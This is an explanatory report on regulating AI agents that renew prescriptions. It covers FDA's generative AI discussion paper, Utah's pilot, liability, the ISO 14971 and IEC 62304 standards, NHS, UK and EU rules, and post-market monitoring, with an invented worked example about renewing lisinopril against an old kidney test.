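In January 2025 FDA also issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices generally. According to AMA's *The states are stepping up on health AI regulation*, the draft recommends how companies should describe a product's intended use, validate its performance and communicate the results. It also covers user interfaces and cybersecurity. It is unclear whether FDA has since finalised the draft, but even final guidance would not be binding.

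### FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority to adopt the paper's ideas.

The paper would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. From least to most independent, a function can provide neutral information, give advice that directs someone to act, act under supervision, or act autonomously. FDA's examples of fully autonomous action include prescribing, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

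The risk depends on the treatment as well as on how independently the software acts. According to Innolitics, FDA rates autonomous antibiotic prescribing for confirmed strep throat as less risky than autonomously starting a clot-dissolving treatment for stroke. Advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high even if the software makes no changes itself, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower its rating. A lisinopril renewal would presumably rank below an apixaban renewal, although the agent takes the same action in both cases.

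A riskier function would need stronger evidence. FDA suggests testing the complete product, not just the language model inside it, on up to ten kinds of ability. Several of them match failures that researchers have already found in agents:

- escalating when necessary, without sending everyone to an emergency department
- admitting uncertainty
- adjusting doses for weight and kidney function, and converting units
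- giving consistent answers when the same question is repeated or reworded
- noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for a human before an irreversible step

The company would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The options, from least to most demanding, are past patient records, shadow mode, actors playing patients, clinicians judging real cases, and a prospective study. FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

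FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician when a task has no single right answer, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A median clinician may be a low standard for escalation. In the home-monitoring study by Kim and colleagues, individual clinicians caught only 69.5% of the readings that needed action, so an agent that matched them would miss about 30%.

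The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release can bankrupt a small company and tests only one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring continues for as long as people use the product.

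Monitoring a sample of renewals is poor at catching rare errors. If clinicians review a random 5% of renewals, a fault will on average have harmed about 20 patients by the time the sample includes one of them, and the reviewer still has to notice the error. Closer monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for a larger trial when the drug is an acne cream, but a poor one when it is a blood thinner.

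The comment period ended on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals, counts more than 500 submissions with widely varying advice. Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. But guidance may not be enough. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), written by lawyers, says that testing devices much as medicine tests doctors would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

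### Approving changes in advance

A company normally has to make a new submission to FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. A predetermined change control plan lists the changes the company expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the risks involved. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without another submission.

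For a lisinopril agent, a plan might let the company install a newer language model if it extracts facts from 2,000 recorded conversations at least as accurately as the old one. The plan should set a separate limit for dangerous errors, because a new model could make fewer errors overall but more often record that a patient isn't taking ibuprofen when the patient has gone back to it. The test becomes less useful if the conversations enter a new model's training data, a problem that FDA's paper raises about public benchmarks.

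Device makers don't control every change to their products, because many agents run on another company's language model, which that company may update at any time. FDA asks how to handle such updates, and Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed versions and advance notice. FDA also suggests that model developers could confidentially file details of their training data, known failures and update commitments, which device makers could then cite. Filing would be voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

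### Who may authorise a prescription

States license health professionals and decide which of them may prescribe. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, explains that Utah's agreements waive or adapt state rules on licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing, which are written for human prescribers.

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law", and any refill needs the prescriber's authorisation. Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh argue in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a state waiver does not settle whether an agent meets this requirement. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, Gerke says the Act's plain text calls for a licensed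 human. She adds that Doctronic's tool does not appear to have gone through FDA's premarket review, that the pilot "might be a violation", and that FDA has taken no action on it.

Utah has only promised not to treat renewals by Doctronic's software as unlicensed practice; it has not licensed the software. Utah's defenders could argue that "licensed by law" means licensed by the state, so the state can decide who qualifies, but the software would still need a license under that reading.

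They could also point to the physician named on each order. This argument is convincing while a physician approves every renewal, because a licensed human has authorised it. It is much weaker once the agent sends orders itself, since the named physician may know nothing about the patient. Gerke and her co-authors' case is therefore strongest against the later stages, which Doctronic had apparently not reached by early December.

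Companies cannot rely much on FDA's silence, because the agency could change its position. Pharmacists are at risk too, since federal law treats a drug dispensed without a valid prescription as misbranded.

Controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants, have stricter rules. The prescriber needs a registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration as well as state authority, and each prescription must come from an individual practitioner for a legitimate medical purpose. Pharmacists may not refill prescriptions for the most tightly controlled medicines, so a patient needs a new prescription each time. A state waiver cannot change these rules. All three of Utah's active pilots avoid controlled substances.

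The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorises it and FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the product. Utah's renewal pilot would meet at most the first condition. The bill's sponsor, Representative David Schweikert, argues that technology can improve adherence and reduce costs. Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, objects in ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) that the bill does not specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician must review the prescriptions.

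A 2023 version of H.R. 238 never left committee. The current bill went to a House committee in January 2025 and was still a proposal when Gerke discussed it in 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Should states experiment?

Michelle Mello assessed the Utah pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026. According to the summary in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but finds little evidence of how well the system performed before launch, and she criticises the lack of plans for independent evaluation or public results. Utah has since partly addressed this criticism by publishing some results and starting an independent evaluation.

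Physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for preventive care, and automatic renewal removes that opportunity. For example, a woman who comes in to renew her lisinopril might also get an overdue cancer screening. The loss is much smaller for patients who have no regular doctor.

In the Los Angeles Times, Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for the medical AI company Counsel Health, argues for state experiments. He says that many patients are choosing between AI and no care, and that state trials can supply evidence for later federal policy. To avoid 50 different standards, he proposes a federal minimum that would require independent evidence of safety and effectiveness, as well as adversarial security tests, before any release. Utah's pilots would probably not have met that standard when they began.

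FDA's device rules clearly cover an AI agent that prescribes alone, but the agency has not enforced them against Utah's pilot. Zikry's claim that the most autonomous medical AI is the least regulated therefore describes enforcement better than the law.

Companies can lawfully collect evidence under an investigational device exemption, so the need for evidence does not by itself justify bypassing federal review. The exemption covers only the device rules, so a trial in which software signs the prescriptions would still have to satisfy the federal prescription requirement, and a physician might have to authorise each order.

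States are taking different approaches to medical AI. According to Zikry, Utah, Arizona and Texas are building frameworks to speed up its use. Utah's permission rests on its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which allows only temporary waivers, so permanent permission would presumably need new legislation. New York lawmakers have introduced a bill that compares clinical AI to practising medicine without a licence and could prohibit even basic medical guidance. California requires disclosure to patients when AI is involved, which alone would not stop an agent from prescribing.

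More restrictions may follow. In March, a resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (AMA, 2026) called for model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing. In November, the association adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, according to AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* Neither document is law, but state legislators often use model bills.

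The federal government may also challenge state laws. A December 2025 executive order directs agencies to look for state AI rules that conflict with national policy, and raises the possibility of suing states or using federal funding to pressure them. Sheppard Mullin notes that the order does not remove states' authority over medical practice. A ban like New York's seems more likely to be challenged than Utah's waivers, which fit the order's aim of faster deployment.

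### Who pays when a renewal causes harm

Suppose the woman on lisinopril gets another 90 days of tablets even though a test on file shows that her kidneys are failing, and she then goes to the hospital with dangerously high potassium. She could bring several kinds of claim.

An injured patient who sues for malpractice has to show that a clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable clinician and so caused her injury. If she sues for product liability, she has to show that the software was defective, for example because a safer design was feasible. She could also sue the health system, which is responsible for its employees' negligence and for its own mistakes in choosing or supervising the AI agent.

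| Claim | A physician approved the renewal | The agent acted alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malpractice | Would a reasonable physician have noticed the test result? | No clinician judged this request, but a supervising physician might be liable for poor oversight |
| Product liability | The developer can argue that the physician should have caught the error | The developer has fewer people to blame, but may argue that software is not a product |
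| Institutional liability | The employer answers for the physician, and perhaps for giving reviewers too little time | The health system may be at fault for installing the agent without access to laboratory results |

Approval therefore tends to shift liability from the developer to the physician, even if the physician had only a few minutes and the screen did not show the test. Approval is a weak basis for assigning blame, because trials show that clinicians often follow wrong advice from software. Removing physicians' liability altogether would also be risky, because they would have less reason to check the advice.

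When the agent acts alone, courts have to choose a liability standard. They could ask what a reasonable physician would have done, or whether the product was defective. The first standard is close to the Utah AI office's view that a company exercising clinical judgement should face the same liability as anyone else.

The first standard is easier for patients because they don't have to find the fault inside a language model. Under the second, the difficulty of proving a fault depends largely on how the developer built the agent. If a written policy lets the agent renew lisinopril without checking creatinine, a lawyer can point to the missing line and to the log of the rules the agent applied. Proving a fault in a learned policy may require expensive expert testing.

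The developer's route to market also affects liability. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let state-law claims about a device's safety proceed against a device with 510(k) clearance. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review, blocks many such claims. A patient harmed by a 510(k) product like UpDoc's would therefore probably have more legal options than one harmed by an agent with premarket approval.

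### The doctors' position and the developers' reply

In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool under physician oversight, not an autonomous decision-maker. Its October framework for AI agents is more open to autonomy and states that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" (quoted by Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The two positions are compatible if software can take over more tasks while a physician remains legally responsible, but this arrangement would rule out an agent that prescribes on its own authority.

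The October framework assigns liability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The developer would be liable for a wrong dose rule, a hospital for disconnecting the laboratory data, and a physician for approving a renewal despite a visible high potassium result. This division is sensible and resembles the views of the prescribers LaRocco and colleagues surveyed, who held organisations more responsible than the individual clinician.

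*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association also wants to restrict indemnification clauses, which can make a software customer pay the vendor's legal losses. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 70% of the fault to the developer, 20% to the health system and 10% to the physician. If the health system has agreed to indemnify the developer, it pays the developer's share as well as its own, $900,000 in total. The developer then has little financial reason to fix the problem.

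The American Medical Association decided in November to seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice, NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports. When a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the association wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician.

Protecting physicians who reject an AI agent's advice would help them resist bad recommendations, but it could also encourage needless refusals. A physician who stops a safe apixaban renewal can cause a stroke. The law should therefore protect reasoned refusals without excusing physicians who reject every renewal without reading it.

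Other provider groups have asked FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

Developers and their allies have responded in different ways. Zikry accepts that patients need a clear path to accountability and thinks courts can adapt malpractice law to AI. The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model developers, concentrates on regulation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports rating devices by independence and consequences, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment.

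Developers can also fairly argue that they do not control everything that affects safety. A hospital may supply outdated records, raise the escalation threshold to shorten a queue or give reviewers only two minutes per case. But the developer usually decides which facts the agent requires before it acts. A developer that lets the agent renew prescriptions without a kidney test result cannot put all the blame on the hospital for not supplying one.

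## Clinical safety standards and the rules in the European Union and United Kingdom

Device law differs between countries, but manufacturers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly use the same international standards, published by the standards organisations ISO and IEC, to show that a product is safe. Following the standards is voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow them has to convince the regulator in some other way that its product is safe.

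ISO 14971, a risk management standard, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. ISO (2025) repeats this definition in draft guidance on machine learning. The manufacturer identifies a hazard, traces how it could lead to harm, and estimates the severity and probability. It then compares the risk with a limit it set beforehand, chooses a control if the risk is too high, and evaluates the remaining risk.

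### A renewal based on an old kidney test

The woman on 20 mg of lisinopril has a creatinine result of 0.9 mg/dL on file, but the test is three years old. The hazard is that the agent treats this result as current. Harm could follow in five steps:

1. Her kidneys slowly fail after the test, and nobody repeats it.
2. She asks for a renewal, and the record system returns 0.9 as her latest result.
3. The rule engine checks the value but not the date, and approves 90 days of tablets.
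4. She keeps taking 20 mg while lisinopril and potassium build up in her blood.
5. The potassium disturbs her heart rhythm.

In the standard's terms, step 4 is the hazardous situation and step 5 is the harm. The distinction matters because many patients who reach step 4 are not harmed. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* explains that the probability of harm combines the chance that the hazardous situation arises with the chance that it then causes harm.

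The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2,000 of every 10,000 renewals rely on a creatinine result more than 12 months old. In 40 of those (2%), the patient's kidneys have since failed badly enough to make the dose dangerous, and 4 of these patients (10%) suffer serious harm before the tablets run out. That rate of 4 per 10,000 renewals exceeds the manufacturer's limit of 1, which was set because the harm can be fatal.

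One control is to escalate every renewal with a creatinine result more than 12 months old. If clinicians miss 20% of the 40 dangerous cases, 8 of those renewals still go ahead and cause an expected 0.8 serious harms. ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to check whether a control creates new risks, and this one delays renewals for 1,960 patients whose kidneys are fine. If 5% of them run out of tablets and 1% of those are seriously harmed, the delay causes about 1 more serious harm. The total is about 1.8, which is still too high.

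The manufacturer could add a one-week bridging supply and a blood test under a standing order, so the clinician sees a new result. Suppose reviewers then miss only 5% of the dangerous cases and 10 patients run out of tablets.

| Control | Serious harms from failing kidneys | Serious harms from gaps in treatment | Total per 10,000 renewals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Escalate old results | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
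| Escalate, bridge for a week and repeat the test | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The 0.5 in the last row includes 0.3 from the extra week of tablets for patients with failing kidneys. The residual risk (the risk left after the controls) is now within the limit.

The control then has to exist in three forms:

- **A rule.** If the creatinine sample is missing or more than 12 months old, the engine escalates, authorises seven days of tablets once, and orders a test. The age runs from the day someone took the blood, not from the day the result entered the record.
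- **A test.** Testers submit renewals with samples one day inside and one day outside the limit, with no date, with a date in the future, and with a three-year-old sample that a hospital transferred yesterday. The software passes if it renews only the first.
- **A monitored figure.** Each month, someone compares the sample dates for 100 completed renewals with the laboratory's own system. The number of samples past the limit should be zero.

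The monthly check has to use the laboratory's system, because a count from the agent's own log would be zero even if the log's dates were wrong.

Even a perfect date check would not protect a patient whose last kidney test was two months ago if her kidneys failed last week after a stomach illness. This is a separate hazard and needs its own control, such as a question about recent vomiting or diarrhoea.

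### Why warnings come last

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on safety information and training. If the risk is that lisinopril will be renewed based on an old kidney test, the safest design is to leave the drug off the formulary. A rule that blocks the renewal is a protective measure. A message such as "check that kidney function is up to date" is safety information.

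The order reflects how much each control depends on someone's attention. Blocking the agent from ordering a drug works even when staff are busy, whereas clinicians override roughly half or more of medication alerts. But blocking every drug with a hazard would leave the agent nothing to renew, so manufacturers also have to weigh the lost benefit.

Escalation belongs partly in the second group and partly in the third. Stopping the order is a protective measure, because it works even if nobody reviews the case. Whether the clinician makes the right decision depends on what they read and how carefully, as with a warning. In its risk estimate, a manufacturer should therefore treat the block as fully effective but use a measured miss rate for the clinician's review. In the example, lowering that rate from 20% to 5% prevents 0.6 serious harms per 10,000 renewals.

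### Software that gives different answers

IEC 62304 sets out how to develop and maintain medical software. It covers planning, requirements, architecture, testing, release, maintenance, version control and the handling of reported problems. Manufacturers first classify the software by the harm a failure could cause: class A for no injury, class B for non-serious injury only, and class C for death or serious injury. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), class C requires the most documentation, including a detailed design.

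The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, points out that manufacturers must assume for this classification that the software will fail. A rule engine that releases lisinopril would therefore probably be class C. The engine's checks are a reason to put the language model in a lower class if the model only proposes doses that the engine can reject, but not if it also supplies facts that the engine cannot check, such as whether the patient takes ibuprofen.

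Ordinary software testing is based on the assumption that a program that passes a test once will pass it again. A language model given the same conversation twice can record "yes" for ibuprofen in one run and "no" in the next. If it makes this mistake in 5% of runs, a single test has a 95% chance of missing it. Twenty runs have a 64% chance of catching it at least once, and about 60 runs are needed to raise that chance to 95%. The test plan also needs a pass mark, since eliminating every error may be impossible and "usually right" is too vague to test against.

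IEC 62304 has a category, software of unknown provenance, for components that the manufacturer did not develop under the standard. The manufacturer has to state what it needs from the component and review the component's known faults. This is practical for a database with a published list of bugs, but much less so for another company's language model, because nobody can list its faults.

A revision is in progress, but the Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that publication might slip to 2029. The committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing another. The 2025 draft would replace the three classes with two levels. It also has an annex on AI, but IntuitionLabs reports that the annex adds no mandatory requirements.

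Guidance on risk management for machine learning arrived sooner, in June 2026, when ISO published a technical specification. It does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky", since language models meet the specification's own definition of machine learning. NSF, which advises manufacturers, praises the specification's 15-row table of hazards and six-level scale of autonomy, but notes that it lists problems such as drift and gives no method for measuring them. The developer of a conversational renewal agent can use the specification's method but cannot claim that it covers the product.

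### Closed loops with tablets

IEC 60601-1-10, *Medical electrical equipment — Part 1-10* (2007), covers controllers that measure something in a patient and adjust treatment in response, as automated insulin systems do. It applies to adaptive controllers and neural networks as well as simpler controllers. The manufacturer has to specify how the controller should perform, identify disturbances that could disrupt it, and validate the whole control loop, including the patient's response.

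The 2020 amendment requires the equipment to be able to log the target, the controller's output, the measurement it controls and any other patient measurement it uses. It also requires the risk analysis to consider uncertainty in the manufacturer's model of the patient. The target can be a range or a clinical protocol under the amendment.

An agent that raises a patient's lisinopril dose to lower blood pressure also forms a closed loop, though a slow one that relies on the patient to take the tablets. The standard formally covers electrical equipment, so it may not apply to software that only sends orders to a pharmacy, but it is still a useful template. The disturbances here would include missed tablets, a new painkiller, hot weather and a badly fitted blood pressure cuff. The log would have to record the dose the patient actually took, which the agent can learn only by asking.

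The standard defines the controlling element as one whose output has a "deterministic relationship" to the measurement. A neural network with fixed weights can meet this definition because the same input gives the same dose, but a language model that picks a dose by sampling words does not. A rule engine makes the dose calculation deterministic, but not a model's extraction of the facts used in that calculation.

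### Hazard logs and safety cases in the NHS

England's National Health Service has two clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both require a risk assessment and a named clinical safety officer, a registered clinician responsible for the safety work.

The hazard log is the central record. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks manufacturers to show each hazard's history in it, from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. The entry for the old kidney test would list its five steps, give the estimates before and after the controls, and link to the rule, the test and the monthly figure.

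The safety case is the argument built on that log, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the renewal agent it might run as follows:

- **Claim.** The agent is acceptably safe for renewing lisinopril for adults at one group of practices.
- **Argument.** Each known hazard is within its limit, and so is the total risk.
- **Evidence.** Test results, the reviewers' measured miss rate, and records from a period when clinicians approved every renewal.
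- **Assumptions.** Laboratory results arrive daily, and a clinician opens each escalated case within two working days.

The manufacturer's safety case and the hospital's must rest on compatible assumptions. The manufacturer may not know that one hospital's system replaces the sample date with the transfer date, and only the hospital can confirm that it has enough clinicians. A safety case also omits any hazard that nobody thought of, and whoever writes it usually wants the product approved. An independent reviewer should therefore look for missing hazards before checking the arithmetic.

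The legal force of these standards is changing. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that this work is legally required. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states the duty more precisely, saying that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Since July 2025, Parliament's wording for such standards has been "must comply", and since February 2026 the duty can extend to IT suppliers. However, NHS England expects these changes to apply only to future versions of the standards.

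The same review acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them wanted to keep the standards mandatory. They also identified gaps in AI governance and in how the standards cover interactions between complex systems, and thought enforcement was too weak. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

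### Device rules and prescribers in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI as a medical device when its purpose is medical. Great Britain still uses older classification rules than the EU, and many AI products fall into class I, the lowest-risk class, where manufacturers can certify their own products. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that a national commission set up by the MHRA found that these products' risks and benefits are poorly understood as a result, and that some may need outside review before use.

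The commission published its recommendations in September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a system in which new AI models would start under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorisation as evidence from real use accumulated. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, public access to safety information about each device, and stronger enforcement powers. HTN adds that MHRA would authorise some model changes in advance, much as FDA does with change control plans.

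This resembles Utah's stages, but a national device regulator would run it. According to minutes reported by HSJ and relayed by Patient Safety Learning, the commission also discussed agents specifically, and members thought they should show competence before taking on riskier work, as human professionals do. The commission separately discussed a lighter review before release for developers with good track records. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) record that this idea was theoretical and not under active development. It seems safer to base trust on one product's record at one task, because a company's good record with acne creams is weak evidence about its agent for blood thinners.

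None of this is law yet, and the government has still to publish its response.

Device approval would not let an agent prescribe. Under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, a prescription-only medicine normally needs a prescription from an appropriate practitioner. Appropriate practitioners include doctors, dentists and suitably qualified nurses, pharmacists and some other professionals, each within limits. Software is not on the list, so an agent can prepare a renewal for a practitioner to sign but cannot issue it.

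Repeat dispensing, an existing practice in England, offers a way to automate much of the work without changing this. A prescriber authorises up to a year's supply in advance, and a pharmacy releases it in batches after checking that nothing important has changed. An agent could ask the questions needed for that check and send doubtful cases to the pharmacist or prescriber. Patients would get much of the convenience of Utah's service, but only if they already had a prescriber.

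### Two sets of EU rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, the class of software that informs treatment decisions depends on the harm a wrong decision could cause. The examples below are inferences from the rule's wording.

| Class | Possible harm from a wrong decision | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IIa | Less than serious | Choosing an acne cream |
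| IIb | Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | Renewing a drug that can cause treatable kidney injury |
| III | Death or irreversible deterioration | Renewing apixaban |

An agent that doses lisinopril could fall into either of the upper classes, since the drug can cause high potassium, which is usually treatable but can kill. A separate rule puts closed-loop treatment devices in class III, and a regulator might apply it to an agent that adjusts doses by itself. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it is sold. The same agent could therefore need outside assessment in Ireland while its manufacturer declares it class I in England.

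A device that contains AI and needs a notified body is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which adds further duties. Three of them matter most for a prescribing agent:

- **Risk management.** The provider must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The order of controls is similar to that in ISO 14971, and a provider can combine the two processes.
- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically, and those who provide and use it must keep the logs for at least six months.
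- **Human oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

Six months is a short time to keep records of a 90-day renewal, because kidney damage may be discovered after the tablets have run out, and a complaint may come even later. Kumar and Jha's sample specification, in which records are kept for seven years, is a better model.

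The oversight duty has to match the system's risk and autonomy, and it does not require a clinician to approve each renewal. An agent could therefore in principle act alone while someone monitors it and can intervene, but stopping the agent would not recall an order it had already sent.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment delays the duties until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that standards and support are ready first. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education.

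Machinery was exempted from the direct application of the AI Act, but medical devices were not, so device manufacturers are expected to have to comply with both the Act and medical device law, according to a Mondaq article on the provisional deal. This overlap may shrink, because later legislation can limit AI Act duties that device law already covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

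Neither law decides who may prescribe. EU medicines law refers to prescriptions from a qualified professional, and each member state decides who qualifies.

### After release

In the EU, a manufacturer must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Great Britain adopted similar deadlines in June 2025. As with Utah's reporting duties, the time limit starts only when the company learns of the incident, and it may never hear of a hospital admission. The company would find more of these cases by messaging patients a few weeks after each renewal to ask about hospital visits than by waiting for complaints.

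Serious harms are too rare to serve as an early warning. At 0.6 per 10,000 renewals, a service with 1,000 renewals a month would expect one about every 17 months. Operators need figures that can reveal a problem sooner. In the worked example, 20% of renewals, or about 200 a month, should escalate because of an old kidney test. With only chance variation, the count would almost always be between 162 and 238. If it fell to 120, patients might be having more blood tests, but a hospital might also have started sending transfer dates in place of sample dates, which would make old tests look recent.

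Drift is a gradual change in a system's performance, often because the patients or the data have changed. NSF reports that, under the new ISO specification, manufacturers should plan how often to check for drift, what triggers retraining, and when to return to an earlier version. It does not give the thresholds, so the clinical safety officer and the manufacturer have to agree on them before release.

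When the underlying language model changes, the hazard log can be used to decide what to retest. The rule on old kidney tests uses a date taken directly from the laboratory's data, so a new model should not affect it and a short check is enough. The painkiller question depends on how the model interprets the conversation, so it needs a full retest with repeated runs. Even if the new model makes no errors in 300 varied conversations with patients who take painkillers, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

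According to Greenlight Guru, earlier US guidance suggests returning to a previously validated model if performance leaves the accepted range. This works only if the old model still exists, so a manufacturer that rents its model from another company should have a contract that keeps the old version available until the new one has been shown to work.

Some events should switch the agent off without a meeting:

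- It releases an order that breaks a hard limit, which means that something has bypassed the rule engine.
- Laboratory or prescription data stop arriving, or their format changes.
- The model's version differs from the one that passed the tests.
- A monthly audit finds a renewal based on a sample past the age limit.

After a serious incident, staff have to judge how much of the agent's work to stop. If the agent failed to ask a patient about bleeding, that might justify stopping it from dosing blood thinners while statin renewals continue, but a fault in identity checks affects every drug. The person on duty must be able to stop the agent without the manufacturer's permission, and restarting it should require the safety officer's approval.

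When an AI renewal service is switched off, clinicians have to take over its work, whereas an insulin pump can fall back to a stored rate. At 1,000 renewals a month and four minutes each, the clinicians' monthly workload would rise from 13 hours, for the 200 cases they already review, to 67 hours. Without a plan for that work, managers may hesitate to switch the service off. The plan could use pharmacists and short bridging supplies, and give priority to patients whose tablets will run out first.
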